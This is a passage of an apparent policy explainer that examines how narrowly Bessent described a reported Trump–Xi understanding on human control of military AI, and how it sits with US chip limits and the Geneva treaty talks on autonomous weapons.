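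Bessent's version is also narrower than it first appears. He began with "any military decisions" but then spoke of "major military actions" and launching a "major military operation". A quadcopter that kills one person is probably not a major operation. On the narrow reading, the agreement would forbid a machine from starting a war, which Musk had worried about in 2017, but allow the weapons that the 2015 letter was about. Bessent also did not say what it means for a human to be "involved", a word at least as vague as "meaningful human control".

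When Bessent said that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous", he was using the administration's new term for AI of every kind, including software that armies already have. A listener could easily think the two presidents had agreed to limit superintelligence.

Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, AsiaOne reported. Earlier that week, his government had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. In Geneva the same month, American diplomats helped weaken the proposal for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which could have put a promise about human control into law.

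*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
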